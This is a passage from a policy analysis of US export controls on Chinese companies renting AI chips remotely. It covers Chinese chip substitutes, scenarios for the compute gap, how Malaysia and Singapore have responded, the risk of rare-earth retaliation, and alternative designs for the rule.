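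These comparisons with Nvidia matter for companies that want to train the largest models, but a military laboratory doesn't have to match Nvidia's output. If Huawei made only a tenth of the two million chips that CFR assumes, it would still have enough to fill 25,000 eight-chip servers.

Chinese chips are slower, but usually fast enough for this work. According to Garcia Herrero, two of the best, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100. At that speed, eight of them would take three and a half to six days to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, compared with 37 hours for eight H200s. This estimate assumes that the software runs equally well and the model fits in the chips' memory.

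Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A laboratory with few engineers could lose more time to these problems than to the chips' slower speed, which may help explain why PLA units keep asking for Nvidia chips.

Older chips would also be enough for the smallest jobs. Gupta and colleagues trained their warship detector on ten Nvidia P100s, a chip released in 2016. The substitutes are therefore good enough for most specialised military training, though a poor replacement for a large rented cluster.

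### Does renting keep China dependent on American technology?

Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Rhodium Group tested how two policies would affect the gap between the computing installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies. Under the first, Chinese companies would rent computing through the largest American cloud providers. Under the second, the United States would strictly enforce limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

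| Ratio of US to Chinese computing in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Huang's argument is strongest if strict enforcement causes Chinese production to grow quickly. The ratio would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, and the United States would have given up the rental business without widening the gap. If Chinese production grows at the same speed regardless of US policy, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in both columns.

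The second assumption looks closer to the truth, though the evidence is not conclusive. Tan notes that Beijing was already requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips while they could still rent American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. All three companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, so renting did not stop them from buying Huawei's. Tighter controls could still make the Chinese government spend more on chip production.

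Dependence on rented American computing is useful to the United States only if the government can threaten to cut off access. Tan argues that the government can use a rental ban only once, so imposing it too early would give up future leverage for a small immediate gain. But Tan also points out that without rentals, Chinese companies would have more reason to want licences for American chips that are slightly better than their own. BIS kept some leverage in November by choosing to review large rentals case by case, which lets it still grant or withhold permission.

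### Would the United States lose sight of what China is doing?

Tan also says renting might let American intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI developers, but considers the value of that information an open question. The information would mostly be about commercial companies, since the PLA has good reason to keep secret work off foreign machines.

The US government doesn't seem to have had a clear view of rentals abroad. In August 2026 BIS was still working out in which countries Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, though intelligence agencies may have known more. The argument that the government can monitor rentals is stronger for data centres in the United States, where it has more legal power to collect information. If Chinese companies rented through large American providers, as in Rhodium's scenario, they would probably be easier to monitor, but they would also get more computing.

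### How have Malaysia and Singapore responded?

Opponents of the controls warn that countries with many data centres could turn to Chinese suppliers. Malaysia was already considering this before the November rule. According to a September Bloomberg report cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), but had signed nothing. The United States had warned in 2025 that using that chip anywhere could break American export rules.

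Huawei would struggle to supply the whole region. Tan notes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export, so a large shift to Chinese chips is unlikely in the next year or two. It becomes more likely if Chinese production grows. Tan worries that countries that gave up American chips might also abandon American technical standards and rules for handling data.

For now, data centres seem keener to find replacements for their Chinese customers than to switch away from Nvidia chips. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for the B300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, were falling in November. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity to American customers.

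Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. On 12 November, before the rule came out, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later he said that operators should comply with the new US restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

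After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry told its investment agency to notify data centres not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). The instruction goes further than the Entity List, which generally doesn't cover services, so a cooperative host government can close part of the gap that American law leaves open.

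That cooperation has limits. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia. But he told parliament on 1 December that he would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. BIS's rule mainly concerns chips that data centres import, so his remarks apply to it only partly, but they suggest that Malaysia would resist a demand to exclude Chinese companies altogether.

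*S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but can help American authorities check how companies use the chips. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, because most sales recorded there go straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on this trade. The two governments also agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

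### Who pays for the controls?

Malaysia has much more at stake. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investments, more than a third of all approved investment, according to Mustaffa. The chief executive of a property consultancy told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects relying on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. But the manager also said that operators sometimes reserved extra electricity to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

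Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, 31 per cent of it from banks in the region. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators. If American rules closed the gap, some of the losses could therefore fall on American investors and on banks in countries whose help the United States needs.

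### Could China retaliate with rare earths?

On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement named a particular measure.

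China's most obvious way to retaliate would be to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were also part of the reason. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

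American weapons manufacturers need these magnets, so a long cut-off could slow American weapons production while the ban on rentals slowed Chinese AI. A cut-off would also hurt China, because foreign buyers would have more reason to find other suppliers and the United States could respond with further controls. The 2025 case shows that China is willing to use this threat, but it is a single case with several causes, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a ban on rentals.

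Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks before the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February to obtain licences, so negotiators could bargain over those licences before then. Rhodium thinks the United States will probably settle on something between a deal and strict enforcement, partly because it fears retaliation.

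### Should a rule cover a whole country or only its military?

In 2023, CSET compared two ways of controlling cloud access. The first would restrict every user in China, but only on advanced chips. The second would restrict any cloud service that supported China's military, security or intelligence services, even on weaker chips.

A country-wide rule requires a provider to establish where a customer is based, which is already hard, and a military-only rule also requires it to find out whom the customer works for. CSET thought military-civil fusion made it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese organisation was purely commercial. Other governments might also disagree with the United States about which organisations to restrict.

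This table shows how both designs and the November 2026 rule would apply to four imaginary customers of a Japanese data centre that has no other Chinese customers.

| Customer | Country-wide rule | Military-only rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-linked university in China, 8 H200s | Restricted | Restricted if the rule treats the university as military | Not restricted |
| Chinese company training a general model that the PLA later adapts, 2,300 B200s | Restricted | Not restricted | Licence needed |
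| Chinese drug company, 1,000 H200s | Restricted | Not restricted | Licence needed |
| PLA laboratory using a Singaporean front company, 8 H200s | Restricted only if the provider discovers the real customer | Restricted only if the provider discovers the real customer | Not restricted |

A country-wide rule burdens the drug company, which has no connection to the military. A military-only rule avoids that burden but doesn't cover the general model, because the company training it is a civilian customer at the time. The military-only rule also puts more of the work on providers, who would have to investigate small customers as well as large ones.

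CSET thought rules for particular organisations might be more practical than the country-wide design. But both designs would have relied on the limits on US persons, so the Japanese provider could have avoided either.

BIS has since moved towards the country-wide design, but only for large rentals. Its rule depends on where customers are headquartered, as Morrison Foerster notes, and it applies even if no Americans are involved in the rental. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low because it covers almost any AI data centre, but it is very high for a military laboratory that needs eight chips.

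The United States has used the military-only design more narrowly, in the January 2026 conditions on H200s licensed for China. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend a military-only ban to other data centres while keeping the country-wide limit for large clusters. Together, the ban and the limit would cover the first three customers in the table, provided that BIS counted the university as military or named it on a list. They would miss the PLA laboratory unless the provider discovered who was behind the Singaporean company.
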